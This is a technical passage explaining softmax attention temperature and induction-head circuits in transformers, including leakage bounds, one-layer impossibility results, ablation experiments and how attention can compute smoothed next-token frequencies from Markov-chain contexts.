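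No single rate fits the measurements on real models either. Hayase and Karakida let β grow like (ln n)^ξ and looked for the best ξ. On texts longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens, Qwen-7B-Chat predicted best with ξ between 2 and 2.5. When they repeated Nakanishi's experiment with a 124-million-parameter GPT model, ξ between 0.4 and 0.5 fitted the learned multipliers best. They fitted a curve with no constant term, whereas Nakanishi's line had one.

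They then estimated the exponent a second way, from the attention scores alone, by measuring how Λ changed with length. This gave 1.74 to 2.33 for Qwen and 0.52 to 0.69 for GPT, always on the same side of 1 as the other estimates. That is good evidence that the distribution of the scores matters, but the exponents are uncertain because each Qwen estimate uses four lengths that span a factor of four, over which ln n changes by only about 15 to 17%.

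The researchers excluded the between 7% and 9% of Qwen attention rows that had exact ties for the highest score. An appendix describes these rows as attention sinks, where a position receives a head's weight when nothing relevant is found, so the ties are not evidence that heads score matching tokens equally.

Real texts also contain groups of similar distractors, such as repeated passages. *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (Park, October 2026) studies one relevant item among Gaussian distractors whose number grows exponentially with the dimension d. The distractors come in clusters, and scores within a cluster are correlated. The relevant item has a score of about sd, and Park asks how large s must be for it to receive nearly all the weight. Each distractor score has variance d, and d is proportional to ln n, so a constant β in Park's notation corresponds to the √(ln n) growth in the table.

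Under ordinary softmax, the required s falls as β rises and then levels off, so a very large β does no harm in this limit. It can do harm if each distractor's weight is divided by the size of its cluster to stop large clusters from dominating through size alone. In that case, if the number of clusters grows like $e^{\alpha_1 d}$, the required s is smallest at β = √(2α₁) and rises beyond that point. Dividing a weight by k is the same as lowering its score by (ln k)/β, which shrinks as β grows. At high β, one unusually high score in a large cluster can therefore dominate the attention weights despite the correction.

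Park proves that this correction needs s to be at least √(2α₁), even if β is chosen after seeing all the scores. Averaging the scores within each cluster before softmax lowers the threshold by removing chance variation among its members. But the theory assumes only one relevant item. In an experiment with banking questions and a frozen sentence encoder, Park included four relevant keys. Averaging their scores cut the weight on relevant material from 0.626 to 0.465, because it removed useful differences between those scores.

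### When β is too large

With exact ties, β can't be too large, since every increase reduces leakage and leaves the matches equal. A learned head is unlikely to produce exact ties, because the vectors it compares can carry traces of position and context that make the matches' scores differ slightly. If two scores differ by η, the weights differ by a factor of $e^{\beta\eta}$. For η = 0.05, this factor is 1.6 at β = 10, where the head still roughly averages the two matches, and 148 at β = 100, where it almost entirely favors one.

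This can change what the head predicts. Suppose that in A B A B A C A the positions with B score 1 and the position with C scores 1.05. At β = 10, B gets 55% of the weight and C gets 45%. C overtakes B once $e^{\beta\eta}$ exceeds 2, at β of about 13.9, and at β = 100 C gets almost 99% of the weight. A head that raised β from about 10 at 1,000 tokens to 17 at a million, to keep its leakage at 1%, would switch from the more frequent successor to the one with the slightly higher score because the text got longer.

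Equal averaging therefore needs β times the gap to be large and βη to be small. Suppose two match weights may differ by at most a factor R, and write L for the right-hand side of the leakage bound. Then β must be at least L/g and at most (ln R)/η. Such a β exists only if

$$\frac{\eta}{g} \;\le\; \frac{\ln R}{L}.$$

With four matches, 1% leakage and weights within 10% of each other, the match scores may differ by at most 0.94% of the gap at 1,000 tokens and 0.56% at a million. If the weights may differ by a factor of 2, the limits rise to 6.9% and 4.1%. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't help, because it enlarges η and g by the same factor. To meet a limit it exceeds, the head has to make the match scores more uniform or lower the mismatch scores relative to them. A large inverse temperature magnifies small differences between match scores, which is useful when the goal is to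 imitate a rule that picks a single match.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, prove a precise version for two leading scores. Let $x_1 \ge x_2$ be the two highest scores, η the difference between them, and $x_3$ the third highest, strictly below $x_1$. If

$$\beta \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(n-2) - \ln\varepsilon}{x_1 - x_3},$$

then every softmax weight is within ε of its value in the distribution that gives the two leaders

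$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\eta}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e^{-\beta\eta}}{1+e^{-\beta\eta}}$$

and everything else zero. An exact tie gives one half each. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and a distance of 1 to the third score, the condition requires β to be about 11.5. If η = 0.05, the two leaders then get about 64% and 36%, so the split is already uneven at the smallest β that the lemma allows.

The lemma also shows why the order of the limits matters. For a fixed positive η, all the weight goes to the higher score as β goes to infinity, but for a fixed β, the two weights become equal as η goes to zero. Hu and colleagues use the lemma to show that attention can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. Their proof sets aside the small set of inputs on which two scores nearly tie, but near-ties are normal for a head that matches repeated tokens.

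Nearly tied top scores can still get almost equal weights if the other scores are far enough below them. Hayase and Karakida construct an example in which the two highest scores differ by ln 2 / ln n and all the others lie ln n below the top. With β = √(ln n), the top two weights each tend to one half as n grows, and the others tend to zero. At a million tokens, the top two scores differ by about 0.05, the others are 13.8 below the top, and β is only 3.7. The top two tokens get about 55% and 45% of the weight, and the others get almost none.

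Experiments with trained models also point to an upper limit on β, though they do not show that near-ties cause it. Ram, Xia and Soatto (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, trained language models with sharper attention than usual. In a model with 2.7 billion parameters, they divided the scores by a constant between 0.3 and 0.6, which multiplies β by about 1.7 to 3.3. Every setting beat the standard model, and 0.4 was the best. When they let each layer learn its temperature, they had to set a minimum. The standard temperature in this model was 11.3, a minimum of 5 worked best, and lower minimums could make performance considerably worse. Their models also normalised queries and keys, which can limit how far training sharpens attention, so some of the benefit may come from lifting that limit.

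*Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (November 2026) reports a similar result for very long texts. The researchers kept YaRN's changes to the position encoding but cancelled its extra attention scaling. This improved a 4-billion-parameter model's performance on prompts of 512,000 tokens, both with full attention and with a method that skips parts of the text. Hayase and Karakida found the opposite for Qwen-7B-Chat, which did best with scaling about as strong as YaRN's. The two experiments used different models, lengths and tasks, so the best amount of sharpening probably has to be found for each model.

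## How does a transformer find a match and read the token that follows it?

A transformer has to compute the match scores that the calculations so far took as given. The standard method uses two attention heads in different layers.

The earlier head is a previous-token head. At every position, it puts nearly all its weight on the position just before, and its output-value circuit writes a tag into the residual stream that identifies the previous token. In A B A B A C A, positions 2, 4 and 6 get the tag "A came before". The residual stream at position 2 then encodes both that the current token is B and that the previous one was A.

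The induction head is in a later layer. At position 7, its query comes from the current token, A, and its keys come from the tags, so the scores are high at positions 2, 4 and 6. Its values come from the tokens themselves, so it reads B, B and C at those positions. Its output-value circuit then raises the logits for B and C.

No token comes before position 1, but the previous-token head's attention weights there must still add up to 1, so the head can only read position 1 itself. It then tags the first A as if another A came before it, so the final A also matches position 1. A special token at the start of the text prevents this, and the calculations below assume one.

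The previous-token head has to work by position, regardless of what the tokens are. Many models encode position by rotating pairs of components in each query and key by an angle proportional to the position (RoPE). Each pair rotates at its own speed, and the score depends on the distance between the two positions. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a previous-token head of this kind in a model with 127 million parameters. The head's queries and keys were 97–98% the same for every token, so its scores depended almost entirely on distance. The fast-rotating pairs made the score peak at a distance of one. The slow pairs subtracted roughly the same amount at every distance, which pushed all the other scores below zero. The head put 99% of its attention on the previous token. This fell to 8% without the fast pairs and to 75% without the slow ones.

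### The match score as an inner product

Give each token a its own embedding $u_a$, a vector of length 1, and suppose that the embeddings of different tokens are orthogonal, meaning that their inner product is 0. Let Φ be the matrix by which the previous-token head turns an embedding into a tag, and suppose that tags are orthogonal to embeddings and to each other. If $z_i$ is the token at position i, the residual stream there is

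$$x_i = u_{z_i} + \Phi u_{z_{i-1}}.$$

Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, use a construction by Bietti and colleagues in which the induction head's key matrix pairs every token with its own tag:

$$W_K = \sum_a u_a (\Phi u_a)^\top.$$

For a current token q, the score of position i is $u_q^\top W_K x_i$. Orthogonality removes every term of the sum except the one for q, which leaves

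$$s_i = (\Phi u_q)^\top u_{z_i} + (\Phi u_q)^\top \Phi u_{z_{i-1}}.$$

The first term is 0 because tags are orthogonal to embeddings. The second is the ideal match score, which is 1 if the token before position i is q and 0 otherwise.

A real model can't meet these assumptions exactly, because a space of d dimensions has room for only d orthogonal vectors and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Random vectors come close. The inner product of two random unit vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.125 in the 64 dimensions that a head often has for its queries and keys. But among 16,000 random tokens, the one most similar to A would score nearly 0.5 against it. If that token is common in the text, the gap between its score and A's is about half as large, so the head needs about twice the β. Training also places the embeddings of related tokens close together. *In-Context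 Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports a cosine similarity of 0.84 between the embeddings of "National" with and without a space in front, in a model with a billion parameters. A head that compared these embeddings directly would treat the two as almost the same token, which is often useful.

These errors raise the scores of mismatches but leave exact matches tied. The first term in $s_i$, which compares the tag for A with the token at position i itself, breaks the ties. If it isn't exactly zero, it differs between the positions with B and the position with C. With random vectors in 768 dimensions, the typical difference is about 0.05. This is the near-tie from the earlier example, where C overtook B at a β of about 14.

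A blurred previous-token head does more damage. In Wang and Sato's construction, the previous token gets only e times the weight of any other position, so each tag also includes information from tokens further back. The table applies their rule to the running example.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | B | A | C | A |
| Score with a sharp previous-token head | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
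| Score with a blurred one | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.13, and the matches no longer have equal scores. Reducing leakage to 1% now requires a β of about 27, and positions 2, 4 and 6 then get 51%, 28% and 20% of the weight. So an equal average in the second layer depends on nearly hard attention in the first.

### Why the key needs an earlier layer

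An attention score depends on two vectors, one at the position that reads and one at the position it might read from. In the first layer, the vector at position 2 holds only the token B and perhaps its position. That vector would be the same if the text began C B instead of A B, but position 2 should match in only one of these cases. No choice of query and key matrices can separate the two cases unless an earlier head has already copied information about the preceding token into the vector at position 2.

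Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, meaning that the output of one head becomes part of the key of a later head. In Q-composition it becomes part of the query, and in V-composition part of the value.

Q-composition can produce the same result, and Olsson and colleagues reported evidence of it in GPT-2. In Q-composition, the first head attends from the current A back to the earlier As and copies their position embeddings to position 7. The induction head shifts these positions forward by one and attends to them. This works only if the residual stream contains position information, which it doesn't under RoPE alone. It also works less well when there are many matches. The first head would copy the average of the embeddings for positions 1, 3 and 5, so even with orthogonal position vectors, each successor would score only 1/3. With m matches the gap is 1/m, so β has to grow in proportion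 to m. Under K-composition each position carries its own tag, so the gap stays at 1 however many matches there are.

Olsson and colleagues tested whether shifted keys are needed by changing the architecture. They let each head mix each position's key with the previous position's key, in a proportion learned in training. One-layer models, which had never formed induction heads, then showed the jump in context use that normally accompanies those heads. Two-layer models made the jump earlier than usual.

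### What one layer provably cannot do

In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied the task of outputting the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or a blank if there is none. They proved that a one-layer transformer with h heads, embedding dimension m (not the number of matches) and p bits of precision can do this for texts of length n only if hmp grows at least in proportion to n. Two layers can do it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension and about log n bits of precision, as long as the vocabulary is no larger than n.

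The proof uses two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has the position of the bit he needs. If only Alice may send a message, it must contain at least k bits, since she doesn't know which one Bob needs. Their inputs are then combined into one text. Alice's bits fill every second position. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he needs, zeros before the others, and another question mark at the end. The bit he needs is the token that followed the earlier question mark, so a transformer that solves the task outputs it.

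In a single layer, each position's contribution to a head's output depends only on its token, its place in the text and the final question mark. Alice can therefore add up the contributions from her positions without knowing Bob's tokens. She sends him the totals, which take a number of bits proportional to hmp, and Bob adds his own part to get the answer. Since she has to send k bits, hmp can't be much smaller than k, which is about half the length of the text. The argument fails with two layers, because what Alice's positions contribute in the second layer can depend on Bob's tokens.

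The final question mark has only one match, so averaging over all matches gives the same result as reading the latest one. The bound therefore also holds for the equal average.

The theorem limits models of ordinary size less than it may seem to. The model that Fittschen and colleagues trained has 12 heads per layer, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, a product of about 147,000, and it reads 2,048 tokens at a time. The theorem doesn't rule out one such layer solving the task at that length. But it allows queries, keys and values to be any functions, while a real head has only a few matrices to compute them. The simpler argument about missing information probably better explains why one-layer language models fail in practice.

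*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each, and no feed-forward networks, are enough to find a match and read the token that follows it. Wang and Sato show that three layers can do this without position encoding.

### How to recognise the heads

Prefix matching and copying each have a score, which researchers usually compute on random tokens. For a sequence of s random tokens followed by the same tokens again, Şahin and colleagues define the prefix-matching score as

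$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1},$$

where $A_{j,k}$ is the weight that position j puts on position k. Position s + i holds the second copy of token i, and position i + 1 holds the token that followed the first copy. A perfect head scores 1. Fittschen and colleagues measured about 0.006 in untrained models, with s = 128.

The copying score measures a head's effect on the logits. Olsson and colleagues computed how much the head changes the logit of each token in the sample, subtracted the average change and set negative results to zero. They then took the attended token's share of the remaining increase and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1.

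A head can do well on one score and poorly on the other. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that helps translate between English, French and German. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85, but its copying score was only 0.20. Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B have a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, with the highest reaching 0.98. They chose heads by this score alone, so strictly speaking they studied prefix-matching heads.

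### Induction heads and in-context learning

Much of the interest in induction heads goes back to Olsson and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 that these heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction loss) to about 0.4 within a short window early in training. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window. They acknowledged that their evidence was causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones.

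The claim has held up only in part. Şahin and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters and excluded from the training loss the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could have predicted. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no such effect. They also tested both models on 34 tasks whose answers can't be copied from the prompt, such as naming a country's capital after seeing five examples. With prompts that never contained the right answer, the model with weak copying averaged 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. So models can learn this kind of task from examples without induction heads suddenly forming. Şahin and colleagues also found that the measure from 2022 mostly reflects copying, which would explain why it rose just when the copying heads appeared.

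Function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task, seem to matter more than induction heads for learning from examples. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing function-vector heads hurt this learning more than removing induction heads did. Induction heads mattered more for predicting tokens late in a text.

### What happens when researchers remove them

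The most direct evidence comes from ablation, which means disabling part of a model and measuring what changes. Crosbie and Shutova took the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced each head's output with its average over other text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In one of their tasks, the model sees ten labelled examples and decides whether a new four-letter sequence repeats a pair, like X H X H. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

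| Change to the model | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Random 1% of heads removed | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 1% removed | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Top 1% kept, induction attention blocked | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| Random 3% of heads removed | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| Top 3% removed | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Top 3% kept, induction attention blocked | 58.7% | 61.2% |

In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about ten heads. The rows with blocked attention are the most informative because the heads keep working and lose access only to tokens that followed earlier tokens of the same kind as the current one. Blocking attention does about as much harm as removing the heads, and more in InternLM2-20B. Removing heads also hurts performance on ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% of heads eliminated 63.8% of the benefit of having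 examples, compared with 11.8% for random heads.

However, hard matching on a single token could not solve the letter task. The model gives its answer after a colon, so every earlier colon is a match. Crosbie and Shutova balanced the examples, so half the labels after those colons are "Foo" and half are "Bar", and an equal average over them would be no better than guessing. The heads must either give more weight to the right labels or work with other parts of the model that do.

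Removing induction heads has a clearer effect when the task is closer to pure copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on synthetic token sequences when their induction heads were removed. A model with 3 billion parameters also got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

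These experiments don't show whether the induction heads depend on previous-token heads, as the two-layer account requires. When Fittschen and colleagues removed both previous-token heads from their model, the prefix-matching score of one induction head fell from 0.70 to 0.01. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a complementary test in a small two-layer model. Removing the first layer's direct effect on the model's output, while still letting the second layer use the first, lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so the first layer contributed almost entirely through the second. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports similar evidence from a larger model, Google's Gemma-2 9B, which can pick up from examples like 1 + 1 = 3 that it should add one to every sum. Without its previous-token heads, the model went back almost completely to ordinary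 addition.

Fittschen and colleagues also moved the circuit into a new model. They trained a model on 100 million words of English, replaced its vocabulary and embeddings, and trained it again on 30 million words. It did much better than a model that started from random weights. They then copied only the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a random model, and it gained 79% of that advantage. With six random heads instead, it gained 37%. When they reset the original layer and six chosen heads in the trained model, it kept 6% of the advantage.

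In the strongest test, they wrote the circuit into a random model by hand, using measurements of the trained model but none of its weights. This gave 102% of the advantage. They set the average score of a match to 12, which corresponds to β = 12 in the ideal case and should put over 99.8% of the weight on the right token in their test sequences. The heads scored only between 0.74 and 0.81 before training, so the mismatches did not all score zero. The advantage had shrunk to about 1% after 300 million words, because by then a model that starts from random weights has built its own circuit.

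Their hand-built version needs parts that the two-head picture leaves out: first-layer heads that copy the current token into a separate part of the residual stream, and a feed-forward network that writes the same constant vector at every position. The previous-token heads use that constant to attend by distance alone. When the researchers set the feed-forward network's output to zero in the trained model, attention to the previous token fell from 99% to 3%. When they instead replaced the output with its average, attention to the previous token was 100%. This may partly explain why *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that removing the feed-forward network in an induction head's layer can hurt copying as much as removing the head.

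### Matching more than one token

A match on one token is often too weak to be useful, since nearly anything can follow a word like "the". A head can instead compare the last two tokens and use the number that agree as its score. Suppose the running example is two tokens longer, A B A B A C A C A. The final A has four earlier matches, followed by B, B, C and C, so a one-token head gives B and C equal weight. But the final A comes right after a C, and so does only one of the earlier As. The token after that earlier A, the C at position 8, scores 2, while the other three successors score 1. As β grows, all the weight goes to position 8.

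The same head also works when no match is longer than one token. In the original A B A B A C A, the final pair, C A, has not occurred before. Positions 2, 4 and 6 each match on one token and tie for the highest score, so the head averages over them equally.

Trained heads do use longer matches. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, studied two induction heads in a small two-layer model. To test a hypothesis about which routes through the network were important, they kept the real text on those routes, fed a different text into the other routes to these heads, and compared the loss on each token. The minimal circuit, with one previous-token head and one-token matches, explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect. Letting other first-layer heads pass on the same tokens raised this to 48.6%, and a window of three tokens raised it to 55.2%.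 It reached 73.5% after they accounted for one head also raising the probability of tokens that had appeared anywhere earlier.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, reports a more favorable result for a similar model. Replacing the induction head's attention with exact one-token matches, plus some attention to the first token, kept about 65% of its benefit. Two-token matches added another 10%. Scherlis compared changes in the loss, so better predictions on some tokens could cancel out worse ones on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a stricter test that counted every difference as an error. Both experiments show that one-token matching is part of what these heads do and that including longer matches describes the heads more accurately.

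To match two tokens instead of one, the first layer must tag each position with the two tokens before it and keep their order, or A B would match B A. The query must also include the token before the current one, which only an earlier head can supply, so the circuit uses Q-composition as well as K-composition. The obvious design has one first-layer head for each step back, so the number of heads grows with the length of the match. A single head can also do this by weighting recent tokens unequally, so that the mixture preserves their order. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for matches of any fixed length. In a trained model, the size of the residual stream is likely to be a tighter limit than the number of layers. The hand-built circuit uses 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions for the current token and another 64 for the previous one, and every further token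 in the match would need its own dimensions.

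## What does an equal average over the matches predict?

An equal average over the matches gives each token a share equal to the fraction of the current token's earlier occurrences that it followed. Suppose the head's values are one-hot vectors with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. In A B A B A C A, with the entries in the order A, B, C, the successors of the three earlier A's are (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The head outputs their average, (0, 2/3, 1/3), which gives B a share of 2/3 and C a share of 1/3.

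If there are m matches and $m_y$ of them are followed by y, then entry y of the average is $m_y/m$. These frequencies form the empirical conditional distribution of the next token given the current one. An induction head with this output is called a statistical induction head.

The frequencies are also the best fit to what has happened so far. Suppose B follows each A with an unknown probability p and C follows otherwise. The probability of getting B, B and C in that order is p²(1 − p), which is largest at p = 2/3, the frequency of B. The estimate is noisy with only three matches. If p is 2/3, the standard error is about 0.27, compared with 0.027 for 300 matches.

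### What the average loses

Attention weights add up to 1, so the average doesn't show how many matches went into it. The output is (0, 1, 0) whether A has occurred once before and was followed by B, or has occurred a hundred times and was followed by B every time. The second case is much stronger evidence for B, but later layers get the same vector from the head in both.

The average also gives zero probability to every token that hasn't yet followed the current one. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives to the actual next token. If a model used the raw frequencies as its prediction after A B A B A C A, its loss would be infinite if the next token were A.

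### A prior token restores the count

Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in Proposition 8 of *Spatial Induction Heads* that one extra position fixes both problems. Let every match have the same score a, with β already multiplied in, and let every mismatch have a score of minus infinity. The extra position, a "prior token", has the score a + ln(Vα), where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and α is a positive number. Its value is the uniform vector, with 1/V in every entry.

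Each match adds $e^a$ to the softmax denominator, and the prior token adds $e^{a+\ln(V\alpha)} = V\alpha e^a$. Entry y of the output is therefore

$$\frac{m_y e^a + V\alpha e^a \cdot \frac{1}{V}}{m e^a + V\alpha e^a} = \frac{m_y + \alpha}{m + V\alpha}.$$

The prior token has the same effect as adding α imaginary observations of each possible successor. In the running example, with V = 3 and α = 1, the output is 1/2 for B, 1/3 for C and 1/6 for A. If there is only one match and B follows it, B now gets a probability of 1/2. If there are a hundred matches and B follows all of them, it gets 101/103, or about 0.98. If nothing matches, the prior token gets all the attention weight and each possible successor has a probability of 1/3.

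This is the Bayesian estimate if the true probabilities after each token come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. With α = 1, every list is equally likely in advance. A smaller α favors lists that put most of the probability on a few tokens. Averaging the probability of y over this distribution, with each list weighted by the probability it gives the observed successors, yields (count + α)/(matches + Vα).

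For a language model, $\alpha$ would have to be small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and $\alpha = 1$, the prior token would count as much as 50,000 matches, and B would get 3/50,003 in the running example. The prior could also be nonuniform, for example to favor tokens that are common in general. If each token $y$ has its own $\alpha_y$, the same derivation works with a value proportional to the $\alpha_y$ and a score of $a$ plus the logarithm of their sum.

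In the hard limit, the extra position that signals a failed search loses all its weight as soon as there is one match. The prior token instead keeps a share of Vα/(m + Vα), which shrinks gradually as matches accumulate. To keep this share, its score before multiplication by β must stay close to the matches' scores, exceeding them by ln(Vα)/β, which is 0.11 for V = 3, α = 1 and β = 10. If β doubled and this difference stayed the same, the prior token would count as nine imaginary observations instead of three.

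Leakage has a similar effect even without a prior token, because each mismatch counts as $e^{-\beta}$ of a match. With β = 5 and one match, the mismatches together count as about 6.7 observations in a text of 1,000 positions and about 674 in a text of 100,000. A prior should not get stronger just because the text is longer, so leakage is a poor substitute for a prior token.

### Transformers that learn to count

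Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers on a task for which these smoothed counts are almost exactly the best possible prediction. Each training sequence came from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next token's probabilities depend only on the current token. Most chains used two or three distinct tokens. The researchers drew a new table of transition probabilities for each sequence, with every possible list of next-token probabilities equally likely. The models couldn't memorise the tables, so they had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence.

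If there are k possible tokens and the current one is i, the optimal prediction for token j is

$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k},$$

where $c_{ij}$ counts how often j followed i and $N_i$ is the number of transitions from i. This is the prior-token formula with α = 1. It is only almost exact because the researchers drew the first token from the chain's long-run distribution, so that token carries a little extra information. The difference becomes negligible in long sequences.

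They also gave weights that make the two-layer circuit described earlier compute the frequencies, using one head per layer and no feed-forward networks. Each position's vector has three blocks of k entries, for the current token, the previous token and the output. A factor c multiplies the scores in both layers. As c grows, both layers approach hard attention and the output block approaches $c_{ij}/N_i$. The construction has no prior token, so it produces raw frequencies without the optimal formula's smoothing.

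Trained models reached nearly optimal loss, and their attention matched the construction. They got there in stages, which Edelman and colleagues identified by comparing the model's output with three simple strategies. The running example shows how different these are:

| Strategy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: ignore the text | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Unigram: count all tokens | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
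| Bigram: count successors of A | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The models began close to the uniform strategy and quickly moved to the unigram one. The loss then barely improved for a long time, until it dropped sharply as the models switched to the bigram strategy. This second drop in loss never occurred in one-layer models.

The unigram stage seems to delay learning of the bigram strategy. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where unigram counts were useless, the models learned the bigram strategy much faster, even when tested on the original chains. The researchers explain the delay with a simplified model that has no softmax. In the two-token case, the first training step already pushes the second layer towards matching each token with itself, and the corresponding weights grow about four times as much as the others. But the first layer initially favors the current position, and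 it favors the previous position only after the second step. The theory also predicts a temporary bias towards looking back an odd number of tokens, although only looking back by one is useful. The researchers found the same pattern in trained transformers.

The simplified model outputs 2 for B and 1 for C in the running example, not 2/3 and 1/3, because without softmax it doesn't divide by the number of matches. Unlike an equal average, this kind of attention distinguishes one match out of one from a hundred out of a hundred. The disadvantage is that its output grows with the length of the text.

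### Counting or remembering

Instead of counting, a model trained on a limited number of chains can store them in its weights, work out from the text which one is in use, and predict from the stored probabilities. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studies this choice in two-layer models with chains of ten tokens.

With fewer than about 94 training chains, the models never developed a statistical induction head and memorised the chains instead. With more, they went from unigram counting to a statistical induction head in one abrupt step. After enough further training, many of these models switched to memorisation, because it gives a lower loss on the training chains. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that this switch stops happening at about 7,000 chains, where the model can no longer store and retrieve them all.

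In the memorising models, the second layer spread its attention widely over the sequence instead of picking out matches. It averaged an encoding of every pair of neighbouring tokens, and a feed-forward network then converted this average into a prediction. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the average from one chain's sequence into the model's processing of another's, the model predicted according to the first chain. Good predictions from context therefore do not show that a model averages over matches.

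Remembering the chains helps a lot in short texts. In a comparison of ideal predictors with 128 chains, the predictor that stored the chains came close to its best loss after about 100 tokens, while the counting predictor needed about 10,000 to become comparable. The counting predictor has to estimate ten separate lists of probabilities, one for each possible preceding token, and each transition provides data for only one of them.

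Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) also found the switch from memorising to counting in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*. They trained models on between one and 10,000 chains of 30 tokens, and the induction pattern appeared only when both the number of chains and the model were large enough. When they randomly relabelled the tokens in every sequence, a single chain was enough, because relabelling makes stored probabilities useless and the model has to use the context.

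The experiment also suggests that training fixes a model's prior. Lepage and colleagues trained models on chains with α = 0.1, which makes a few successors much more likely than the rest, then tested them on chains with other values. A model with ordinary learned embeddings did very well near 0.1, but its error rose significantly as α increased. A model given new random embeddings for every sequence did slightly worse near 0.1 but better at large α.

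### Counting after longer contexts

In a Markov chain of order k, the next token depends on the last k tokens. To estimate its probabilities, we find earlier occurrences of the same k tokens in the same order and compute how often each token followed them. With k = 2, the running example has no matches because its final pair is new. Longer contexts make matches rarer, so a prior matters more.

Edelman and colleagues trained attention-only models on chains of order 2. Models with three heads per layer passed through uniform, unigram and bigram stages before reaching the correct strategy. Models with one head per layer never did better than the bigram strategy. Earlier theoretical constructions for order k also needed either k heads or a third layer.

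*What One Cannot, Two Can* needs only two layers with one head each because it also uses the feed-forward network between them. The first head reads the k previous tokens with weights proportional to 3, 9, 27 and so on, from newest to oldest. For k = 2, the previous token gets 1/4 of the weight and the one before it gets 3/4. The resulting mixture identifies both the tokens and their order, since A B gives 3/4 A and 1/4 B, while B A gives 3/4 B and 1/4 A.

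The mixture at each position describes the tokens before it, so it can serve as the key. The query must describe the last k tokens, including the current one. The construction computes the query from the existing mixture rather than using an additional head. The oldest token always has more than two thirds of the weight, so the feed-forward network can identify it with a threshold. The network then removes that token and adds the current one. The second attention head compares queries and keys by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for an exact match and less than 1 otherwise. As β grows, the head's output approaches the order-k frequencies.

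The drawback is a small gap. Suppose the last two tokens are A A. A position that follows A B has a mixture of 3/4 A and 1/4 B, and its cosine with the query is $3/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.949. The gap is only 0.051, compared with 1 for single tokens. For k = 3 the smallest gap of this kind is 0.0035, and each further token divides it by about nine. With four matches among 1,000 tokens, keeping leakage to 1% against such near-misses could require a β of about 200 for k = 2 and 2,900 for k = 3. The small gap doesn't affect the proof, which lets β go to infinity, but it would make long matches difficult to separate this way in a trained model.

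The cosine also ranks positions poorly when there is no exact match. If the text ends in C A, a position after B A shares the latest token with the query and scores 0.1, but a position after A C scores 0.6 because it has the same two tokens in the wrong order. A head that counts tokens that match in the same place would score the position after B A higher.

Training can nevertheless produce a similar pattern. In a two-layer model with one head per layer, trained on chains of order 3, the first head attended only to the three previous tokens, with weight increasing from the nearest to the furthest. The second head's attention closely resembled the ideal pattern for matching three tokens. The paper's proof that gradient descent finds the solution covers only order 1, in a simplified model whose feed-forward network already works correctly.

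### When the matches need equal weights

A head sometimes has to match a context whose tokens aren't adjacent. Kazemian and colleagues study cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change state in steps. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from the pattern of states in its neighbourhood. In the simplest case, there are two states and the neighbourhood is the cell itself and the cells to its left and right, which gives eight patterns and 256 possible deterministic rules. A random rule instead gives each pattern a probability for each next state.

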